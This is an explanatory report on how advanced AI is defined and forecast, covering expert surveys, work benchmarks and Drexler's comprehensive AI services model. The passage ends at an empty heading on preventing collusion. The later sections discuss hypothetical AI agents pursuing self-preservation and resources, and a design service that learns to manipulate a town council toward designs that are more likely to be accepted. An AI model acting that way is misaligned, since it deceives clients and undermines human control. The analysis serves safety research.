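If AI proves theorems early, HLMI isn't necessarily closer, because HLMI arrives only when AI can do the last remaining task. In 2023, respondents put installing the electrical wiring in a new home 17 years away, and a proof about fluids doesn't bring that closer. HLMI might be closer if theorems came early for a reason that also applies to wiring, such as faster AI progress generally. Respondents' revisions don't help much in deciding whether that happened, because their HLMI date doesn't seem to be based on their forecasts for individual tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved the 32 tasks included in both surveys one year earlier on average, but moved HLMI thirteen years earlier.

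## A single system that does a large share of paid work

A broadly capable system is a single system that can do a stated share of paid tasks, such as 90%. A few difficult tasks, like wiring a house, need not delay its arrival, whereas high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives only when machines can do every task.

This idea resembles one of Karnofsky's routes to transformative AI, in which systems with "very broad" abilities transform the economy, possibly quickly.

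### Karnofsky's detailed definition

Karnofsky thought that his short definition, which compares the effects of AI with the agricultural or industrial revolution, left a lot of room for judgment. He therefore added a longer one. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
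- AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over 50% of total world wages, or both.
- A technology centered on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about jobs and wages comes closest to describing a broadly capable system. It is looser than HLMI because the AI may cost about as much as a human worker and doesn't have to do the work better than people do.

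The definition uses wages from 2016 because AI would change which work people are paid to do. If machines took over bookkeeping, employers would stop paying people for it, and bookkeeping would shrink as a share of current wages. AI could then do more and more of the old work without ever being able to do the work that earns half of current wages. Fixing the year avoids this problem but leaves out every kind of job that has appeared since.

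Measuring a system's share of paid work by jobs can give a very different result from measuring it by wages. A world of 100 full-time workers might have 70 farm workers earning $5,000 a year and 30 office workers earning $40,000. AI that could do only the office work would cover 30% of jobs but 77% of wages, while AI that could do only the farm work would cover 70% of jobs but 23% of wages. Both would meet the condition, although the first might be pure software and the second would need robots.

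Karnofsky expected AI this capable to be enough for a major economic transformation. He also thought it would probably far surpass people in some areas, and so meet one of the other conditions, but he said neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

AI could meet the longer definition without meeting the shorter one, because the condition about jobs and wages concerns what AI could do rather than what it brings about. Suppose AI could do the work behind 55% of 2016 wages at a competitive price, but licensing laws kept it out of most workplaces. It would meet the longer definition without causing the transition that the shorter one requires.

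The short definition doesn't imply the longer one either. Suppose AI could do the work behind only 40% of jobs and wages, but helped physicists develop cheap fusion power decades early. If fusion then transformed the economy, AI would have brought about a transition, which meets the short definition. It would not meet the longer one, because AI could not have replaced the physicists, it could do the work behind less than half of jobs and wages, and the technology driving the change was not centered on AI.

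Karnofsky accepted these gaps because he thought anything meeting the longer definition would quite likely meet the shorter one. The longer version also gives people more definite criteria for deciding whether transformative AI has arrived.

Whether a single system could do a large share of paid work depends partly on how many different methods the work requires. Karnofsky distinguished intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that perform them. If each function needs its own algorithm, AI will advance through many specialized insights. If a few algorithms can perform most functions, progress on a few problems could produce AI that outperforms people in many areas at once.

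He thought that what neuroscientists and AI researchers knew in 2016 was compatible with either view. Recent progress in deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, had given some support to the second. For example, one system had learned to play many Atari games at a roughly human level without separate tuning for each one. He thought it was a real possibility that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI.

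Using the longer definition, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Muehlhauser later explained that the full impact had to be more or less inevitable by then, but did not have to have happened yet. This fits a definition based largely on what AI could do.

### One system and a stated share of tasks

Gruetzemacher and colleagues set a threshold for breadth as a percentage of "human tasks", the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay. The system must do each task in that share at least as well as a typical human.

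"A typical human" makes sense as a comparison only if it means a typical person who does the task for a living. A typical human can't perform heart surgery at all, so a machine that was hopeless at surgery would otherwise pass. The threshold also doesn't include a limit on cost, so a system could qualify even if nobody could afford to use it.

*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) gives 50%, 90% and 99% as possible shares. But in their survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about a single system only at 90% and 99%, because they did not think a broadly capable system that could do only half of human tasks was feasible. Presumably they assumed that a system general enough to do half could do much more.

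Whether one system or many do the work matters to displaced workers looking for new jobs, though probably not to an employer who needs a contract reviewed and an advertisement designed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, a test of AI on freelance projects, give the example of electronic calculators, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. AI with general cognitive skills might be able to. A collection of narrow programs could do 90% of today's tasks and still leave other work for displaced workers, at least until developers built more programs.

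In practice, "one system" is hard to define. Mazeika and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with two sets of supporting software. It completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a computer much as a person does. A broadly capable system should presumably include its tools, since people use tools too. But if the tools include hundreds of specialized AI programs, it is hard to distinguish one system from many.

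### Counting tasks, hours or wages

A threshold such as 50% or 90% also requires a way of adding tasks together. Let x be 1 for a task that AI can do and 0 for one that it can't, and let w be the weight of the task. AI's share of n tasks is then

share = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The weights could be equal, so that every task counts the same. They could also be the hours people spend on each task, or the wages they earn from it. Suppose an economy has ten tasks that take 100 hours a week in total, and AI can do six of them.

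| | Tasks | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Wages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do | 6 | 40 | $18 | $720 |
| Only people can do | 4 | 60 | $28 | $1,680 |
| AI's share | 60% | 40% | | 30% |

AI passes a 50% threshold if every task counts equally, but fails if tasks are weighted by hours or wages, because the six tasks it does are shorter than the others and pay less per hour.

The count depends on how finely a statistician divides the work. If the statistician splits each of the four tasks AI can't do in two, AI can do 6 tasks out of 14, or 43%, and no longer passes by any measure. The work itself and AI's shares of hours and wages haven't changed.

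Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about a percentage of distinct tasks. Taken literally, their question gives restoring a fresco as much weight as driving a truck, although far more people drive trucks. Karnofsky's condition depends on jobs and wages, so a forecast that AI will do 50% of distinct tasks does not imply that AI will meet it.

The choice of weights also makes a large difference in real data. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of working time that people spend on each of nearly 18,000 tasks in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*. The tasks come from O*NET, the US database of occupations, which records how often workers do each task but not how long it takes. So they had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer to do once, then looked for durations that fit those rankings and added up to a normal working day.

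An earlier method of estimating occupations' exposure to AI gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. By that method, language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as planning treatments and keeping records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take only 16% of a massage therapist's working time. Weighting tasks by time also replaced 11 of the 25 occupations on the list of those most exposed. It lowered the figure for most occupations but raised it for the most exposed, where people spend much of their time on analysis or writing. These estimates depend on a language model's judgments, which the researchers checked against data from workers in only some occupations. The estimates also count tasks that AI could help with even if it couldn't do them itself.

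Weighting work by hours is useful for estimating how much of people's time machines could free, and weighting it by wages is useful for estimating how much of employers' spending they could replace. Neither measures how much a society depends on the work. Farm workers may earn little, for example, but a machine that could do only their work would still matter to everyone because everyone needs food.

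### The 2018 conference survey

Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Two, ICML and IJCAI, were general conferences on machine learning and AI, and the third was about human-level AI. The researchers approached attendees at random, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from the human-level AI conference.

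Respondents first estimated what share of human tasks AI could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5% at the time of the survey, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents then estimated how many years it would take for each of five scenarios to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The table gives the median answers, with the mean for a 50% chance in the last column.

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Mean for 50% chance |
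|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many systems, 50% of tasks | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years | 22.0 years |
| Many systems, 90% of tasks | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 65.2 years |
| One system, 90% of tasks | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years | 60.6 years |
| Many systems, 99% of tasks | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years | 78.1 years |
| One system, 99% of tasks | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years | 106.2 years |

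The median answers gave a 50% chance of many systems together covering 90% of human tasks by 2043, and the same chance of a single system doing so by about 2050.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the scenarios with many systems "narrow", but they asked only about when AI systems could collectively do the stated share of tasks. A single system that could do 90% of tasks would meet that condition alone, so it can't arrive before the collective threshold is reached. The median forecasts at 90% are consistent with this, at 25 years for many systems and 32.5 years for one.

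At 99%, both medians are 50 years. Respondents might have thought that only a general system could handle the last few tasks, so the two thresholds would be reached together. They might also have chosen 50 because it is a round number. Fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves gives estimates about six years apart (50.4 and 56.5 years), which suggests that rounding explains at least part of the tie.

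The mean answers at 90% break the rule, at 60.6 years for one broad system and 65.2 for many systems. The means for a 10% chance (27.9 years for one system and 33.7 for many) and a 90% chance (146.4 and 184.2) break it too. This could only happen if some respondents contradicted themselves or if the means for one system and for many systems cover different people.

The means may well cover different people, because the researchers took any answer above 5,000 years to mean "never" and left it out of the calculation for that question. Eight people gave such an answer for one system at 90%, but only six did for many systems. A respondent could consistently answer 1,000 years for many systems and 10,000 for one, but only the 1,000 years would enter a mean. With roughly 150 usable answers, that one answer would raise the mean for many systems by about six years, which is more than the gap between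 the means.

Another pair of means is in an impossible order. For many systems together, the mean wait for a 90% chance of doing 90% of tasks was 184 years, but the wait for 99% of tasks, which can't be reached sooner, was only 175 years. Whatever the cause, a few extreme answers can reorder the means, so the medians are a better guide to what the group expected.

The medians are also in tension with each other, though less so. The median guess was that AI would be able to do 60% of tasks in ten years. If 60% was a middle estimate, the chance of reaching at least 50% by then should have been well above even. Yet the median estimate for when AI would have an even chance of reaching 50% was also ten years.

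People at the human-level AI conference expected one system to reach 90% in about half as many years as other respondents did, after adjustment for occupation, region and gender. This figure assumes that the regression used natural logarithms. The conference group also gave narrower ranges. Their interest in human-level AI may have made them better informed about it, or people who expect it soon may be more likely to attend.

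Few respondents seem to have had much practice at forecasting. The survey included test questions about near-term events, such as whether OpenAI's program would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. Of the 157 respondents whom the researchers counted as experts, 41 gave at least one of these events a probability of 0% or 100%.

The abstract of the published version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), repeats most of these results but gives a median of 15 years for a 10% chance of AI doing 99% of tasks. The earlier version gives 25 years for many systems and 30 for a single system. Its 15-year figure is for a single system doing 90% of tasks, so the number in the abstract may be a copying error.

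### How general models do on samples of paid work

The forecast of 40% by 2023 can't be checked directly because nobody has measured what share of all paid tasks AI can do. The closest evidence comes from tests that give one general model a varied sample of paid work.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, these occupations pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet from reference files. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

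In the October 2025 results, the graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have since been released, so this figure probably understates what AI can now do. It also doesn't measure how many tasks AI could take over. Two human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and someone would still have to check the model's work to find the half or so that was worse than the professional's.

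Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of that checking. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than people, who took 404 minutes on average. But reviewing the result took an expert 109 minutes, and in the 61% of cases where GPT-5 fell short the expert would have to do the task again. The expected time per task is therefore

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. An older model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 12.5% of cases and would have slowed the experts down. These calculations probably treat the models a little harshly, since an expert could often repair a poor draft instead of starting over. Still, they describe people working with AI, and both Karnofsky's condition and HLMI require machines to work unaided.

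The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test of unaided work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done them for clients. The projects include architecture, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

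At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators rated nearly half of the AI deliverables as poor and over a third as incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and code for charts.

Scores have since risen quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the update to July 2026 and gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Part of the gain may come from the supporting software, which the Center for AI Safety also improved for this round.

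GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on about 39% of GDPval tasks but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. The projects usually take longer and involve much more video, sound and 3D design. GDPval tasks also come with precise instructions, and GPT-5 did worse on them when the researchers shortened the instructions and left it to work out the context. Estimates of the share of paid work AI can do therefore depend heavily on which work researchers sample.

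The launch results of the Remote Labor Index also depend on how projects are weighted. Mazeika and colleagues calculated what each agent would have earned if clients had paid it the professional's price for every project it completed. Manus would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, although it completed 2.5% of the projects. The choice of measure also changes the ranking. xAI's Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% compared with 1.7%) but would have earned less ($858 compared with $1,180).

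Each of these scores measures a single agent, so they suit the idea of a broadly capable system. Mazeika and colleagues also defined a collective measure, autoflation. For each project, they take the cheapest acceptable result from any agent or the professional, then calculate how much this lowers the cost of the whole set. Ten specialist agents could produce high autoflation if each cheaply completed a different tenth of the projects, even though none would come close to being broadly capable. Autoflation was also close to zero at launch.

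### Task length and reliability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. A two-hour horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model works on it.

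METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it would need longer tasks to tell the strongest models apart.

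Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a time horizon concerns how long a task takes on one occasion, not how much of a worker's time the task occupies. It therefore doesn't measure the share of paid work a model can do. A receptionist may spend the whole day on three-minute calls, while an auditor works on one report for a month. A model with a one-hour horizon could in principle handle most of the receptionist's day but none of the auditor's report.

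Horizons measured on software may not apply to other work either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours. If that horizon applied to these projects, Opus 4.6 should have completed roughly half of them, but it completed 4.17%. The comparison is rough because the standards for success differ, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. Many of the projects require an agent to look at a rendered building or play through a game and notice what is wrong, and Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check such work.

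Success half the time is also a low standard for paid work. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. If one mistake spoils the result and the system can't correct it, the chance of finishing the job properly is about 36% (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it is about 82%. A system that notices its own errors can do much better, so weak self-checking is especially harmful in long jobs.

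Results from a newer test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, fit this pattern. It ranks models on 122 professional workflows from 55 sub-industries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as being at the forefront of professional work, but the model passed only 42.6% of the tasks. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%, although its overall score was 77.4%. If the score gives credit for partly correct work, models often get most of a workflow right without completing it.

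Some failures also matter much more than others. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate GPT-5's answers on the GDPval tasks where it had lost to a professional. The experts rated many of these answers usable but about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so it gave catastrophic answers on about 2% of all tasks.

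The average task cost about $360 in professional time. A company that used GPT-5's answers unchecked would save nearly all of that, or about $20,000 over 55 tasks. One catastrophic error among them would cancel the saving if it cost more than that. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, while a badly worded product description probably wouldn't. A system could therefore match a typical worker's average quality and still be too risky to use alone in some occupations.

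### Work outside the tests

The designers of these tests removed several common features of work to make the results comparable. GDPval omits tasks that involve communication between people, extensive unwritten know-how or proprietary software. The Remote Labor Index omits projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham of the research organization Epoch AI reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions.

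The largest omission is physical work. GDPval excludes manual tasks, the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require physical labor, and METR's tasks take place on a computer. OpenAI included an occupation in GDPval if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, so a model could do every digital task in one of these occupations and still leave up to 40% of the work undone.

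The need for physical work limits how far software alone can go toward the higher thresholds. If more than a tenth of all paid tasks are physical, as seems almost certain, no system can do 90% of them without controlling robots. A language model that could do nearly all desk work might still cover only around half of human tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left a single system at that level out of their survey, but it may be the first kind of broadly capable system to appear.

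## Comprehensive AI services: general intelligence from many task-focused systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could become as general as any broadly capable system without combining all the abilities in a single system. In comprehensive AI services (CAIS), many task-focused systems would together provide this generality, much as a large company can design, build and sell an aircraft even though no employee could do all three.

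Drexler wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It began as documents that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety, who often pictured advanced AI as an AGI agent that improves itself until it far surpasses people, then pursues its own goals in the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had analyzed that prospect in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Drexler agrees that AI might reach a superintelligent level, perhaps quickly, but doesn't think it has to be an agent.

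### What a service is and how services combine

Drexler defines services as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, one component recognizes objects and another uses the results to plan a path. Drexler says services typically have limits on their results, resources and time, whereas the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* makes these limits part of the definition.

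A bounded task can still be very hard. For example, proving a difficult theorem is bounded if the service stops when it finds a proof or after a week of computing time. Making a company as profitable as possible forever is unbounded because the task has no end point.

Drexler expects most services to be clients of other services as well. Some would only coordinate, splitting up a request, sending the parts to specialized services and assembling the results. A user might see a single conversation window with hundreds of systems behind it.

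He expects AI systems to specialize because knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little in common, so different people learn them in parallel, and a chemical plant's manager needs to know only a little of each. He thinks machines would gain little by merging such work, even without human limits on memory and communication.

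He also cites a translation system that Google described in 2017. It contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts started with the same design and specialized during training, although nobody had assigned them specialties. This is good evidence that dividing labor is efficient, but weaker evidence for separate services, because Google trained the experts and the managing component together as parts of one model.

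A large collection also needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler imagines a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of it, like a tile on a floor, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet. He suggests that developers could build this space with a technique already common in AI, which represents images, sentences or products as lists of numbers (vectors) so that similar things have similar vectors. With vectors for tasks and services too, a program could send each task to the nearest service. A common measure of nearness is the cosine similarity between a task t and a service s:

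similarity = (t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + … + tₙsₙ) / (length of t × length of s)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for how much a task involves language and one for how much it involves vision. Writing a caption for a photograph might be (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity is 0.6 to a translation service at (1, 0), 0.8 to an image-recognition service at (0, 1), and 0.99 to a captioning service at (0.7, 0.7), so the task goes to the captioning service. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. Alibaba used a fast search of this kind to match products to customers across billions of items, which suggests the size of the collection wouldn't be an obstacle. A close match doesn't guarantee that a service does the task well, though, and Drexler allows for other selection criteria alongside similarity.

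### Building new services on demand

Any collection of services has gaps, which CAIS fills with services that develop new services. Drexler regards general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and argues that this ability can be a service like any other.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that can read a new kind of scan. A coordinating service first looks for one that already does this. If there is none, it may find a program that reads similar scans, which a development service can retrain on new examples. If that fails, the development service chooses a network design, trains a new program and tests it. If no known training method works, research services can look for a better one. Each step takes more time and resources than the one before, but can handle a wider range of requests. The finished program then joins the collection, and the next hospital can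 use it immediately.

This seems to require an endless chain of services, each developing the next. Drexler replies that the chain loops back on itself, because development services can also build better development services. Programmers similarly use a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, to produce the compiler's next version. No system has to rewrite itself while it runs, because the product is a separate program that people or other services can test before anyone relies on it.

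The claim that such a collection could meet any demand is partly true by definition. Drexler says the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. Anything useful that an AGI agent could do counts as a possible service, and so does building an AGI agent. A critic can still dispute whether separate systems could be developed and coordinated well enough to become that general. Drexler starts by assuming that advances in AI will let machines take over all human tasks step by step, including the tasks of AI development. Anyone who rejects this assumption has equally good reason to doubt that AGI is possible. But someone could accept the assumption and still think one large system would be cheaper or better than many separate ones.

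Drexler describes the range of services as "asymptotically comprehensive". An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches ever more closely, often without reaching it. Suppose that every year the development services fill half the remaining gaps in a fixed list of tasks. After n years they cover

share = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ

of the list, which is 50% after one year, 75% after two and 99.9% after ten, but never quite 100%. The phrase doesn't imply this rate or any other. It means that coverage keeps growing toward completeness, so CAIS has no arrival date of the kind that researchers forecast for HLMI.

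### Separating learning from competence and function from implementation

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. Drexler argues that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse these two abilities, which normally go together in people but don't have to. An expert who stopped forming long-term memories could still find brilliant solutions, and we would still call that person intelligent.

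AI developers routinely separate learning from doing tasks. They train a system, then release a fixed version that doesn't learn as it works. This is true even of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a system according to numerical rewards for good results. Once trained, the system doesn't need rewards to do its task. A fixed system is also easier to control, because people use the same version that testers examined.

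Drexler uses self-driving cars to show that separate learning can also be faster. If N cars send their experience to a central developer, the developer collects a given amount of it in 1/N of the time one car would need, and can spread the cost of training over all N cars. With 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, the developer gains more than 11 years of continuous driving every day. The developer can also test each update before sending it out, although any flaw the tests miss will reach the whole fleet at once.

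A service's function is also separate from how it works inside, as is usual in software engineering. A delivery company can request a route from a mapping service without knowing how the service calculates it, and the mapping company can replace the method without telling anyone. Drexler applies the same approach to advanced AI. He starts with the behavior that people want and asks what could produce it, rather than starting with a powerful system and asking how it will behave.

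This approach can work even if nobody understands what happens inside a neural network. Developers can still control what information each component receives and what passes between components, and a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. This control is imperfect because a capable system can infer information that developers didn't give it. Drexler accepts this but thinks inference has limits. For example, nobody could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from physics alone.

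### Why a system of services need not be one agent

Much of the theory that Drexler was answering models advanced AI as an agent with a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If an action could lead to n outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u₁ to uₙ, its expected utility is

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

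and the agent chooses the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it were maximizing some function of this kind. It can seem to follow that a superintelligent system, being rational, would try to shape the whole world according to its utility function.

Drexler points out that the conditions for rationality are very easy to meet. A program that never does anything meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no earlier choices to contradict. A translation service could meet them with a utility function that concerns only the sentence it is translating. A system can therefore be rational in this sense without having any goals about the wider world.

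Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Drexler replies that this holds for goals about the long-term future, whereas a service that has two seconds to translate a sentence would waste time by trying to acquire resources. He also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, to argue that a superintelligent system can have a small goal that it achieves in two seconds.

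He also rejects the common assumption that a group of rational AI systems would act as a single agent. Suppose three services review designs A, B and C and settle each comparison by majority vote. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each service is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two votes to one. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A client can also consult one service and then its competitor, which would be impossible if they were a single agent.

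These arguments show that a system of services need not be a single agent, but they don't show that it will never become one. Drexler acknowledges that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that troublesome agent-like behavior could also emerge without anyone intending it. He compares some of what may happen to the global economy, which already acquires resources and improves its technology although nobody directs the whole. He calls such tendencies tropisms and argues that they don't amount to a will. They could still harm people, for example if an automated economy took a town's water supply.

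### Translation: broad knowledge for a bounded task

Drexler argues that to make AI safe, developers can limit its task instead of its knowledge. A system that translates novels and textbooks, for example, has to understand human motives, sports, chemistry and much else to do it well. Keeping the system ignorant would make it translate badly, but however much it knows, its task is only to produce the translated text.

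Drexler's evidence comes from Google's translation systems of 2016 and 2017. Google trained one on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and its quality approached that of average human translators. A later version handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters (adjustable numbers), as many as a single-pair model, and did almost as well as the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar vectors inside the network whatever their language, which suggests that the network represented meaning to some extent independently of language. The systems had become broader, but they still only translated, and they were much more specialized than the large language models that Drexler considered when he updated his model in 2023.

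In this service, one system searches for a good network design, another trains the chosen network, and the trained network translates users' sentences. The example sentences, the measure of error and the limits on computing define the task implicitly, so nobody has to write a formal definition of a correct translation. Drexler expects that as machines take over more of the technical work, people will concentrate on describing what they want and judging the results.

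Drexler also expects competition and cost to keep such systems focused. If developers penalize unnecessary computing during training, abilities that don't help with translation tend to disappear, just as engineers who optimize a race car don't leave room for 40 passengers. More powerful optimization would then make a system narrower, contrary to the usual fear. But the penalty removes only abilities that don't help with the task. Knowledge of human psychology improves translation, so training would preserve it, and someone could use it for another purpose. Drexler says such knowledge could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without constraints.

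### Engineering design: where people decide

Engineering design is a harder test of the model. A useful design service has to understand the physical world, make plans and discuss them with people, the same abilities that make an AGI agent seem dangerous. Drexler divides the work among components, none of which has the task of improving itself or changing the world at large.

| Stage | What the AI services do | What people do |
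|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turn speech, sketches and gestures into an informal description | Say what they want and answer questions |
| Specification | Turn the description into formal objectives and limits | Check and refine them |
| Search | Generate, simulate and score candidate designs | Compare the best options |
| Screening | Look for risks, and compare rival designs | Decide whether to build |
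| Use | Watch for failures and unexpected effects | Ask for changes |

Suppose a town wants a footbridge. The town's engineer describes it to the conversational service and answers follow-up questions, such as whether boats need to pass underneath. The specification service turns her answers into loads, slopes and clearances. The search service then simulates thousands of bridges, starting with earlier designs from a shared library. Another service, trained to predict what people approve of, rejects a design that meets every requirement but would destroy a row of old trees. The engineer receives three options that differ in cost, lifespan and appearance, and the town council chooses one.

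Drexler argues that involving people doesn't slow this process down unnecessarily, because finding out what they want is part of designing a bridge. An AGI agent that designed bridges would have to do all the same work, but the steps would be hidden inside one opaque system.

The service might still manipulate the council's choice. Suppose its developers train it to maximize the benefit its advice produces, and a rejected design produces none. Training then scores each design by the value of the finished bridge multiplied by the chance that the council accepts it. A plain bridge worth 100 with a 40% chance of acceptance scores 40, while a showy one worth 70 with a 90% chance scores 63. The service learns to recommend the showy bridge and to use any wording that makes acceptance more likely.

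Drexler's solution is to optimize advice for the results it would have if the client accepted it. The score is then v alone, so the plain bridge wins by 100 to 70 and persuasiveness adds nothing to the score. Developers would need a reliable way to estimate the value of unbuilt bridges, which is easier than estimating the value of, for example, untried economic policies. Even then, Drexler warns, competition may favor manipulative services if customers choose the service whose advice they like best.

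He extends the argument to military and business strategy. In missile defense or high-speed trading, people may have to let machines act because there is no time to consult anyone. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and an AI system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority. They could still approve whichever option the system ranks first, particularly if they can't judge the options themselves.

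### Whether AGI agents offer compelling value

According to Drexler, people who thought AGI agents were unavoidable gave two reasons. Self-improving AI might turn into such agents almost automatically, or the agents might be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. Drexler replies that AI can speed up AI research through many separate tools, without any one system improving itself, and that AGI agents offer "no compelling value".

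People value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, and development services can supply the ones it lacks. An AGI agent would therefore add little that clients couldn't already get, but would be harder to build and riskier to use. A system that could improve itself would also have to be good at AI development before it became good at everything else. At that point its developers could simply use it to build services.

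Services have practical advantages too. Developers can test components separately and reuse the reliable ones. They can limit what each component knows, and restart it from a saved state so that it doesn't accumulate information. They can also have independent systems criticize each other's work.

Drexler's CAIS model includes some agents, such as self-driving cars, that are stable and have bounded tasks. He also thinks people will probably build AGI unless it is actively prevented, because scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions motivate them to.

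Drexler's argument that there is little incentive to build AGI agents is weakest for clients with open-ended goals. Suppose an investor wants as much money as possible and doesn't want to be consulted. A set of services would keep presenting options, while an AGI agent would act on its own, and not having to decide is part of what makes the agent valuable to this investor. Drexler mentions money-maximizing agents as a particularly difficult problem, but his argument doesn't remove the reason to build them.

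### Description and prescription

The services model both describes AI development and offers advice to developers. Drexler argues that developers already build systems for particular tasks, increasingly with the help of AI tools, and that this pattern can continue up to superintelligent services without any sudden break. He recommends that developers keep to the pattern because he considers it safer than building AGI agents. He thinks it fortunate that his advice matches current practice, since people adopt safety measures more readily when these fit what they already do.

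If most developers turned to open-ended agents, Drexler's description of AI development would be wrong, but his advice might matter even more. It would also be harder to follow. Drexler presents the safe path as one developers can take with little or no loss of speed or usefulness, which is much less convincing if most of them have found reasons to leave it.

### Preventing collusion

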